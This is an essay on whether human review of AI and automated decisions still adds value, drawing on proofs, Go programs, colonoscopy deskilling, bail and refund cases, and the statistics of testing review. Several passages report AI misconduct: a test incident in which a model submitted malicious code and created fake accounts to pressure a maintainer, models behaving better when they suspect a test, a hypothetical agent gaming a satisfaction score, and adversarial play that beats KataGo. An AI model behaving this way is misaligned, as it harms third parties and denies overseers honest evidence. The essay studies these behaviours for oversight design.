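
Proofs are among the easier kinds of work to check. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, and AI can now translate proofs into that language. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Lean version was ready the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

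People still take part in much of this work, but their role has changed. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method, of a kind computer scientists had sought for decades, for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. They describe their own contribution as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

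Only verification could have served as a human override for accuracy. If the people checking the proof had found a gap, they could have repaired the argument or rejected the result. Simplifying a proof doesn't make it more correct, but it lets more people understand it and use its ideas elsewhere. Human simplification would still be useful even if the AI never made another mistake, provided that the AI didn't also become better at explaining.

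Mathematicians can also steer AI agents, much as centaur players steered an engine's search. Carlo Pagano guided a team of Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Nobody has published a test of the same agents without him. They might have failed, taken longer or proved something less interesting.

A mathematician who rejects an inference in a proof that Lean has accepted is making a false override. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. People must judge whether that statement captures the question mathematicians meant to ask, and whether the question was worth asking.

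### Overrides for accuracy and overrides for purpose

A person who corrects a theorem typed into a machine is changing what the machine tries to prove rather than improving the proof. Most of the overrides discussed so far have been *overrides for accuracy*, in which the person and the machine have the same goal but differ on how to reach it. An *override for purpose* stops or redirects a machine that is pursuing something the person doesn't want, however well it does so. Suppose a museum tells an agent to raise its visitor-satisfaction score, and the agent stops sending surveys to people who came on crowded days. The score goes up, but the director should still overrule the agent, and a more capable agent would only have found a cleverer way to inflate the score.

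Chess hardly tests this ability, because the rules fix an engine's goal and no engine has pursued a different one. The closest case is the experimental scoring in correspondence chess, where a weaker player could usefully overrule an engine that was still optimizing for the result under ordinary scoring.

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when nobody has made a typing error in its instructions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examines an incident from that July. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the incident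 is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. Telling the model that the maintainer was a real and unconnected person did not make attacks less frequent, which suggests that it was not attacking because it took the target for part of the test. Ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the attack well either, because the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Better knowledge would therefore probably not have prevented the attack, and greater skill could have made it worse.

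Anthropic similarly asks its models to accept human control because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announces the principles the company uses in training, asks Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. The risk of mistakes justifies overrides for accuracy, but less so as models improve. Models that get better at chess, coding and reasoning don't automatically get better values, so the case for overrides for purpose can hold long after people stop finding errors. Anthropic doesn't present this case as permanent either, since it limits the request to the current phase.

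In the formula for unequal stakes, let e now be the share of tasks in which an agent pursues a harmful goal. Suppose that stopping the agent in such a case prevents 1,000 times the loss caused by a needless interruption, and that checking a task causes a hundredth of the loss of a needless interruption. If the supervisor notices half of the harmful cases and interrupts one harmless task in fifty, she is worth having when e is above about one in 17,000. That could be true even of an agent far more skilled than she is.

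People can also have a reason to override a machine that has done exactly what they asked. A couple may reject a perfect seating plan because they have decided on a smaller wedding. The plan had no error that a better program could have avoided. A program might learn to predict such changes, but it would still need the couple's consent to cut the guest list, because that decision is theirs.

### Whether a weaker overseer would notice

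This case depends on the assumption that the supervisor notices half of the harmful tasks. If she notices only one in a hundred, the threshold rises from one task in 17,000 to about one in 330. If she notices none, she only wastes time and interrupts work needlessly, however dangerous the agent is.

A person overseeing AI agents will probably notice less as the agents improve. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's David Rein says that a model's performance becomes harder to evaluate as the model grows more capable. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* treats this as an open research problem. It calls for tests in which expertise, cost or time limits what human evaluators can do, and for tests with models that might actively try to deceive them. When the institute replayed its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more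 often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could reflect better values or a habit of behaving well when a test seems likely, and an observer who sees only the tests has trouble telling which.

A weak supervisor may also confuse the two kinds of override. To a beginner, an engine that sacrifices its queen to force checkmate seems to be trying to lose. Similarly, a manager who can't follow an agent's reasoning may stop a sound but unfamiliar method because it seems to pursue the wrong goal. Such mistaken overrides should become more common as the agent's methods move further beyond the manager's understanding.

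People sometimes need much less skill to notice that an AI is pursuing the wrong goal than to notice a wrong move. A homeowner who can't check a builder's calculations can still see that he is building a garage where she wanted a kitchen. Similarly, someone who programs less well than an agent can recognise that it has opened fake accounts to pressure a stranger, but they need a record of what it did and have to read it in time to act before the damage is done. Hidden flaws in thousands of lines of working code are harder to spot, and a person less able than the agent would probably need help from other programs to find any.

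## Rare failures and whether people stay able to step in

A person whose overrides make a machine slightly worse on ordinary cases can still be worth keeping if she prevents a rare disaster. This is the best argument for an adaptive reserve. The argument holds only if the machine still has dangerous weaknesses and people can notice them in time.

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people cope with failures in complex systems, uses the term *graceful extensibility* for a system's ability to stretch to handle events its designers didn't prepare for. Every system has limited resources and a limited range of events it was designed to handle. Because the world keeps changing, something outside that range eventually happens, and a brittle system then collapses suddenly.

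Suppose a ferry company's booking program can move passengers to a later crossing when a ship breaks down. Then a landslide blocks the only road to the port. The program keeps selling tickets, but a clerk phones a coach firm and persuades some fishermen to pick people up from the next bay. *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post about Woods's idea, explains that operators end up doing this work because nobody can write a procedure for a failure that nobody foresaw. The operators have to work out a response on the spot and change the system themselves.

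Woods adds that an organisation has to invest in this ability before the surprise comes. If the ferry company employs only as many clerks as it needs on a normal day, none of them will be free to make the calls. His theory is a good reason to keep something that can improvise, but it doesn't show that this must be a person. Woods developed it when software could hardly improvise, and an AI agent might now find the coach firm before a clerk does.

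### One disaster in 50,000 cases

Suppose a retailer's program decides 50,000 refund requests a year and gets 1% of them wrong, at an average cost of $50 per error. Clerks who review its decisions correct 250 of the 500 errors but wrongly overturn 297 (0.6%) of the correct decisions. The net increase of 47 errors costs $2,350, and the clerks' time costs 50 cents per request, or $25,000 a year. On ordinary cases, the clerks therefore cost the retailer $27,350 a year.

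About once in 50,000 requests, though, the program approves a fraud that costs $100,000. If the clerks stop half of these frauds, they save $50,000 a year on average, and the retailer comes out $22,650 ahead. With this rare error added to the earlier break-even calculation, the review pays for itself if the clerks stop more than about 27% of the frauds.

A trial with 5,000 requests would probably mislead the retailer. It has about a 90% chance of including no such fraud, and would then make the clerks look like a waste of money. The retailer would need about 150,000 requests, or three years' worth, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

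The answer also depends on how often the fraud happens, which nobody knows. If it happens once in 500,000 requests, the clerks can save at most $10,000 a year, so they aren't worth their cost even if they never miss one. Anyone who argues for keeping them because a disaster is possible therefore has to estimate how often it would happen, how much damage it would do and how likely people are to stop it.

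Some failures are obvious without any review. If the program stops paying refunds altogether, customers will soon complain, and staff on call can deal with it without having checked thousands of sound decisions or made any of them worse. Checking every case is only necessary for failures that look like normal decisions, which are the hardest for people to notice.

### Simple gaps in a very strong program

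A machine far better than any person may still have gaps that a person could fill. ELF OpenGo, a program that plays the board game Go, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Yet it often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that beginners learn, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

KataGo, a free program that beat ELF OpenGo, had a more serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was stronger than any person. The opponent otherwise played poorly enough that amateurs could beat it.

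KataGo lost 72% of games even when it examined 10 million positions before each move. The winning strategy was also simple enough for human experts to learn, and they used it to beat KataGo and other top programs consistently without help from a computer.

Beating KataGo by ordinary good play is much harder. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone advantage in each game, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. He was still the first professional to win an official game against it, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). The deciding game was a quiet contest for territory, so he apparently didn't rely on the known weakness.

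Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of closing the gap. Adding examples of the weakness to KataGo's training, or training it against an attacker, largely protected it from the original strategy. A program with a different type of neural network could still lose to that strategy when it examined few positions per move. None of the fixes withstood newly trained opponents:

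| Attempted fix | Games KataGo or its replacement lost to new opponents |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer adds examples of the weakness to its training | 56%, with a very deep search (version of May 2024) |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo and an attacker in turn | 42% with a very deep search; 81% to a different attacker with a shallower one |
| A different type of neural network | Also beaten at settings stronger than any person |

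The fixes did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that finding a new winning strategy took more computation than it had against the original KataGo. The newest version tested is from May 2024, so later ones may no longer be vulnerable.

KataGo is good evidence that a program can be far stronger than people on average and still fail in ways that an amateur could avoid. It is weaker evidence about how often such failures happen, because Wang and colleagues found this one by deliberately searching for it. If ordinary opponents triggered it often, KataGo's results would be much worse.

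But a hostile opponent can make a rare failure frequent. A fraudster who discovers the retailer's one-in-50,000 gap will use it every day until someone stops him. Estimating the failure rate from past cases is therefore of little use when someone gains by causing the failure.

A person sitting beside KataGo could probably have saved some of these games. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the original strategy. But the novice would still have to recognise when to overrule a program that played almost every other move better than she could.

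### Why people miss what they are there to catch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, such as watching for failures. But even a motivated person can't keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

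The operator must also take over when something goes wrong. This requires more skill than running the plant on a normal day, but the operator has had less practice than one who runs it by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that early operators of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would not have. The most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

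Rarity alone also makes people miss things more often. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the displays contained one, they missed 30%. Someone who almost always finds nothing learns to stop looking sooner and to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

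The volunteers still caught 70% of the rare tools, far more than the 27% the retailer needs. But the retailer's frauds are 500 times rarer than those tools. A clerk who checks 200 requests each working day would see about one fraud a year and wouldn't know what it looked like, so assuming she'd catch 70% would be unwise.

She also sees that the program has approved the request. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, faulty advice misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI, so knowing that the machine can be wrong is evidently not enough to recognise when it is.

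People may also have personal reasons to agree with the machine. The computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a doctor may see agreeing with an AI as less risky, because she would have to defend overruling it if she turned out to be wrong. A hospital that wants doctors to step in therefore has to tolerate some mistaken overrides.

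### Whether skills fade

Noticing a failure helps little if the person can no longer do the task. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4%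 to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had become less focused when working without the AI. They cite one experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which readers found fewer cancers in mammograms when they expected computer help. The drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it.

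Other changes could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking.

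Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. If the AI helped at all, something else probably lowered the rate, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Alternatively, the endoscopists' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the AI could only partly make up for it.

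*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also lists the objection that two related measures showed no significant decline. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the main measure, but it varies more between patients, so the lack of a significant decline doesn't contradict the main result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. That is more reassuring, but there were few of them, and the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

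*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

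| Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Detection before AI | Detection without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | On days between those with AI | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | After the AI was gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | After the AI was gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. The inexperienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. If so, people kept as backup might regain their skills after a period of working alone, but that would be little help if the machine failed without warning.

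The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the data are compatible with a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%. These endoscopists also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish one, because its endoscopists kept using AI for some patients. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports no decline in unaided detection over three years and more than 4,700 examinations. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study was done at a single centre, and developers of the AI were on the research team. Over three years, ordinary experience could also have hidden a loss of skill.

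Together, these studies make a large and permanent loss of skill look unlikely for experienced endoscopists, but a temporary lapse remains plausible. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials. None of the studies covers anyone who has left the task to a machine for ten years, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about.

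### Training a reserve

Someone who learns a job alongside an AI may never learn to do it without one. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, and distinguishes it from mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes. So a hospital could have doctors who are able to take over from the AI today and none in twenty years, even if its current doctors forget nothing.

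Whether people stay able to step in depends on what the AI does for them while they learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solving logic puzzles could ask a simulated AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which would explain part of the difference. But later performance depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked.

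Surgical trainees had the opposite experience in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*. They practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert would take. They then did better than other trainees in tests without the guidance, probably because they had made every movement themselves. Endoscopists who had trained with AI also had better later results in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), but that study used past records from only six people.

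Feedback can also protect skills. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received feedback on how they were using an AI left less of the work to it. When they were later tested without AI, they scored close to people who had never had it. The feedback may have prevented a loss of skill, but it didn't make AI users better than people who had practised without AI.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, propose scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI switched off, and measuring performance with and without it separately. They think it's often harmless for doctors to practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, as long as someone preserves the skills that people need when the tool fails.

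When doctors practice with the AI off, their patients lose its help, and a doctor may miss an adenoma that the AI would have found. Simulations avoid this risk, but their designers can include only failures they have thought of. Simulations can maintain an endoscopist's skill at spotting adenomas, but they can't fully prepare her for the surprises that Woods has in mind.

### A second model instead of a person

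Another AI model can check every case without getting bored and needs no practice sessions, but it helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. If models chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be 33%.

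Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. A company could avoid the first problem by buying its checking model from another developer, but accurate models from different developers would still tend to make the same mistakes. As models improve, they seem to become less useful for checking one another, at least for the mistakes that remain.

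The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, but the retailer needs to know how often the second model would also approve a fraud that fooled the first. For example, in Go, the strategy that beat KataGo also beat other top programs. After further training, it even beat the one with a different type of neural network at settings stronger than any person. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. A second program of this kind would have been a poor check on KataGo, while an amateur who knew about the weakness might have been a good one.

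People's mistakes tend to differ from a model's more than another model's do, as Zöller and colleagues found with diagnoses. But the doctors in that study hadn't seen a model's answer. A reviewer who starts from the machine's decision loses some independence to automation bias, so a human reviewer isn't necessarily a better check than another model.

A second model can be worth its price even if it shares most of the first one's mistakes. Suppose the retailer adds one that costs a cent per request and rarely raises false alarms. It makes the same mistake as the first program on 70% of the expensive frauds and stops 95% of the rest, which is 28.5% of the total. That saves $28,500 a year, and the model costs $500 a year to run. The clerks stopped half of the frauds but saved only $22,650 after their costs.

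Once the retailer has this second model, the clerks can cover their $27,350 cost only by stopping more than 38% of the frauds it misses, up from 27%. If the two models shared only 10% of their mistakes, so few frauds would remain that the clerks would cost more than they saved even if they caught every one. The case for human reviewers therefore depends on how independent the available models' mistakes are, which can be measured by testing the models on the same failures.

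An automated check can also be independent if it works by a different method. Go researchers have built solvers that prove whether a group of stones can survive, instead of estimating it with a neural network as KataGo does. The retailer could set a fixed rule that no refund over $10,000 goes out automatically. Such a rule works without anyone having to stay alert or in practice, but someone has to know in advance where it is needed.

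Replacing a person with a second model is riskier when the override is meant to correct the AI's goals. If similar training has given both models the same wrong goal, the second has no basis for flagging the first one's actions.

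## How to test whether human override still adds value

An organisation can test whether its reviewers still help by having them and the machine assess its own cases, then counting how many overrides improve the result and how many worsen it. This takes months or years for ordinary errors, depending on how many cases the organisation handles, but for rare disasters it can take longer than any model stays in use.

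### Three sets of answers to the same cases

A fair test scores the machine alone, the reviewers alone and the two together on the same cases, as the experiments with doctors did. Organisations are most likely to leave out the machine alone, because they don't intend to let it work that way, but without that score they can't tell whether human override improves on the machine's results.

Comparing people with and without an AI assistant doesn't show whether human override adds value, because it doesn't measure how accurate the assistant would be alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is an example. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant made people 5.3 percentage points more accurate at checking whether such cases met the legal requirements, from about 88% to about 94%. This is clear augmentation,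 but the reviewers would add about four points to the assistant's accuracy if it would score 90% alone, and subtract about three if it would score 97%.

Running the machine on past cases is usually easy, but the results can be hard to score. In bail decisions, for example, nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved under a different decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with this problem by running a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which they randomly selected the hearings where the judge received an algorithm's recommendation.

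Suppose each group has 1,000 arrestees, and the judge releases 600 who then behave well in one group and 620 in the other. Because the groups are random, they contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so the judge must have imposed bail needlessly on about 20 fewer people in the second group. This gives the difference in error rates between the judge with and without the algorithm, but not either error rate. For the algorithm alone, it gives only a range, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge did not, and how they would have behaved is unknown.

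In Dane County, the algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge more accurate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have behaved well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the judges they studied did worse than their algorithm, so a court can't assume that another court's result applies to it.

Even if the machine alone does best, the people reviewing its decisions may have useful information that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, using decisions about 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. A standard score uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, to estimate who needs hospital care. The doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone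 with a score above 2 was right 66% of the time. However, the rule missed 3% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with 1% for the doctors.

Alur and colleagues then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of 1,000 pairs, the doctors had admitted only one patient and only one turned out to need care. In 42 of those 44, they had admitted the patient who needed it. The doctors had evidently noticed something the score leaves out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners.

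This shows that doctors have something to add, but not that letting them override the score would improve decisions. The test is also valid only if the doctor's decision doesn't change what happens to the patient. And it needs many nearly identical cases, which are hard to find if a machine uses thousands of facts. An organisation with such a machine can instead pair cases that received the same prediction.

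### Logging and judging overrides

The next step is to log every decision in normal work, including the machine's answer, the reviewer's answer and the time taken. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a reviewer made an error because she saw the machine's answer or would have made it anyway. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who read knee scans both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

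Once the outcome is known, someone who can't see which answer came from the machine should judge which one was right. After a year of such judgements, the retailer from the earlier example would learn that its clerks had corrected 250 of the program's errors and spoiled 297 right decisions, a net loss of 47. It would need to judge only the overrides, since the clerks left every other decision unchanged. But if each of those 547 overrides were equally likely to be right or wrong, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 23. A full year of overrides is therefore barely enough to show that the clerks make ordinary decisions worse.

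To estimate d, the share of errors that the clerks correct, the retailer must also know how many errors they let through. An audit of 2,000 randomly chosen decisions that they accepted would find about ten errors, which implies about 250 in the whole year and a d of 50%. Because that estimate rests on only ten errors, the true d could be from about 35% to 68%. The estimate of f, the share of right decisions that the clerks spoil, is much more precise, at 0.53% to 0.67%, because the log contains every false override.

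The retailer can use these two rates to forecast how a better program would change the value of review. At a d of 50% and an f of 0.6%, the clerks improve ordinary decisions only if the program errs in more than about 1.2% of cases. If a new version halved the error rate to 0.5% and the clerks' d and f stayed the same, their net loss would grow from 47 decisions a year to about 174.

### Letting chance decide which overrides take effect

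Some effects of an override don't show up in a log. If a clerk refuses a refund that the program would have paid, the retailer can't see whether the customer would otherwise have kept shopping there. In low-stakes cases, it can find out by tossing a coin each time a clerk overrides the program. If the coin lands heads, the override takes effect, and if tails, the program's decision stands. The retailer then compares how much the two groups of customers go on to spend.

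Tossing the coin only after an override requires far fewer cases than choosing at random which requests the clerks review. Suppose the retailer only wants to know which decisions were right, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the clerks' net loss. With the coin toss, it would need about 1,060 overrides, or two years' worth. With random review, it would need about 368,000 requests, or more than seven years' worth, because review leaves almost 99% of decisions unchanged.

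Where a machine already works alone, people can record what they would have changed without changing it. They may take less care if they know their answers have no effect. If someone spots a real danger, the organisation has to act on it, which removes from the comparison the cases where people matter most.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a machine handles n cases without a failure. If its failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

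(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the machine must therefore handle about 30,000 cases without a failure. If it fails once, the number rises to about 47,000. Even a machine twice as safe as required, with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 cases without a failure.

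Comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂, takes more cases. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For error rates of 0.5% and 0.4%, this is 7.84 × 0.00896 / 0.000001, or about 70,000 cases in each group.

| Error rate without review | Error rate with review | Cases per group | Time for the retailer to test both groups |
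|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 | 3 months |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,000 | 3 years |
| 0.05% | 0.04% | 705,000 | 28 years |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,350,000 | 94 years |

Judging both decisions on the same cases is more efficient. If reviewers correct 15 errors in every 10,000 cases and introduce five new ones, the error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, and about 16,000 cases are enough to detect the difference. But this method requires knowing whether each decision was right, including the ones that never took effect.

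The last row describes clerks who stop half of the retailer's $100,000 frauds. That comparison would take 94 years, and the program, the clerks and the fraudsters would all change in that time, so it will never settle whether review is worthwhile. The formulas also assume that cases are independent and that the mix of cases stays the same. Thirty thousand requests from one summer are little help in detecting a fault that appears only in the Christmas rush.

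### What to do about failures too rare to count

The retailer can plant fake frauds among the real requests and count how many the clerks catch. If they catch 35 out of 50, their catch rate is 70%, give or take 13 points. This gives an estimate within weeks, but it is probably too high, because planting frauds makes them more common and so easier to notice. Clerks may also learn what the fakes look like, so the retailer should keep the fakes secret and change them often. Planted frauds, like simulations, also cover only the kinds of fraud someone has thought of.

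Sending the machine deliberately unusual cases, such as a receipt in two currencies or a request from a customer who has died, tests the machine rather than the clerks. This can reveal which cases it mishandles, but not how often those cases occur.

A drill without the machine shows whether people can still do the job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends drills that measure how long staff take to stop the system. But staff who know it's a drill don't have to notice that something is wrong, which is often the hardest part.

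Near-miss reports describe failures that someone caught before they did harm. Near misses are more common than disasters, so the reports give earlier warning. But nobody knows how many near misses there are for each disaster, and staff may not report those that embarrass them. The retailer will also get fewer reports if it withdraws human review, because fewer people will be there to catch failures.

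Finally, the retailer can watch for changes in the mix of cases, such as a jump in requests from one town or in the share that the program approves. If the mix changes, the old test results may no longer apply. But this only reveals changes in facts that someone records. If a gang starts sending fraudulent requests that look ordinary, the mix will seem unchanged.

### Ways a test can mislead

A test can miss a benefit of human override if nearly all the results are the same, as in correspondence chess, where so many games are drawn. If 99% of a retailer's customers say they are satisfied whoever handles their refund, the retailer should measure money lost instead, or test harder cases.

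The reference answers can also favour the clerks or the program. If the supervisor who trained the clerks decides which refunds were right, she will probably share their habits and count it as an error when the program departs from them. Later outcomes are a better standard. Where none exist, the judges should at least be people who neither trained the clerks nor built the program.

Some overrides have no reference answer because people disagree about what is right, so counting right and wrong overrides doesn't help. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring program whose supplier promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The program picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the supplier's measure, but a recruiter might reasonably consider it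 fair, and a court would look at the context as well as the numbers.

Models may also change before the test ends. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again after every change of model. Testers can still compare any later model with the answers reviewers gave before seeing the old model's. But they need new cases to measure how reviewers behave when they see the new model's answers.

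People may also work differently when they know they are being watched. A clerk in a trial may spend four minutes on a request that normally gets one, so the trial measures what careful review could achieve rather than what the retailer usually gets. Or she may override less because she fears being proved wrong on the record. Comparing review times during the trial with those in ordinary weeks can reveal such changes.

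### When to withdraw review

No single number shows that human review has stopped helping, and a low override rate can be especially misleading. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much support each unemployed person received, and advisers could override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that the advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under those conditions, a low override rate would not have shown that the algorithm was right.

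Several signs together are more convincing, and the organisation should look at them separately for each class of cases:

| What to check | Review has probably stopped helping | Review probably still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, weighted by what is at stake | They do more harm than good in two successive periods, by more than chance would explain | They do more good than harm |
| Planted faults | Reviewers miss most of them, even with enough time and training | Reviewers catch many of them |
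| Errors that reviewers catch | A second program or a fixed rule catches them too | Only people catch them |
| Cases that look identical to the machine | Reviewers can't tell which will turn out badly | Reviewers often can |
| The machine and the mix of cases | Neither has changed since the test | Either has changed, so the test is out of date |

For rare disasters, the retailer can calculate how often a fraud must occur for review to save money. The clerks cost it 55 cents per request on ordinary cases. If they stop half of the $100,000 frauds, they are worth keeping as long as such a fraud occurs more than once in about 91,000 requests. To rule out a rate that high, the retailer needs about 274,000 requests without such a fraud, or five and a half years' worth.

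The test becomes much shorter if the retailer first applies the $10,000 limit on automatic refunds. About 27,000 requests without a serious fraud would then be enough, or just over half a year's worth. An organisation that wants to withdraw review should therefore look for ways to make the worst failure smaller, since it may never be able to prove that a large failure is rare enough.

It can then withdraw in stages:

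1. In a random tenth of one low-stakes class, such as refunds under $50, the program's decisions take effect without review. Clerks still record what they would have done.
2. If the results are no worse, the retailer extends this to half of the class and then to all of it, while clerks audit a random sample.
3. Clerks continue to handle appeals, unusual requests and any class in which their overrides still help. They practise regularly without the program, and someone keeps the authority to stop it.

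The audits should be largest at the start. If 1% of decisions are wrong, an audit of 1,000 decisions will find about ten errors. If the error rate triples, the same audit will find about 30, an increase that is hard to miss. If those 1,000 checks were spread over a year, the retailer would find about one error a month before the increase and two or three a month after it, and might not notice the difference for months.

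The retailer should also decide in advance what will trigger a return to full review, such as a certain number of errors in an audit or a new version of the program. Otherwise managers who have grown used to the savings will be tempted to explain away a bad month. The retailer can restore full review only while it still has enough trained clerks.

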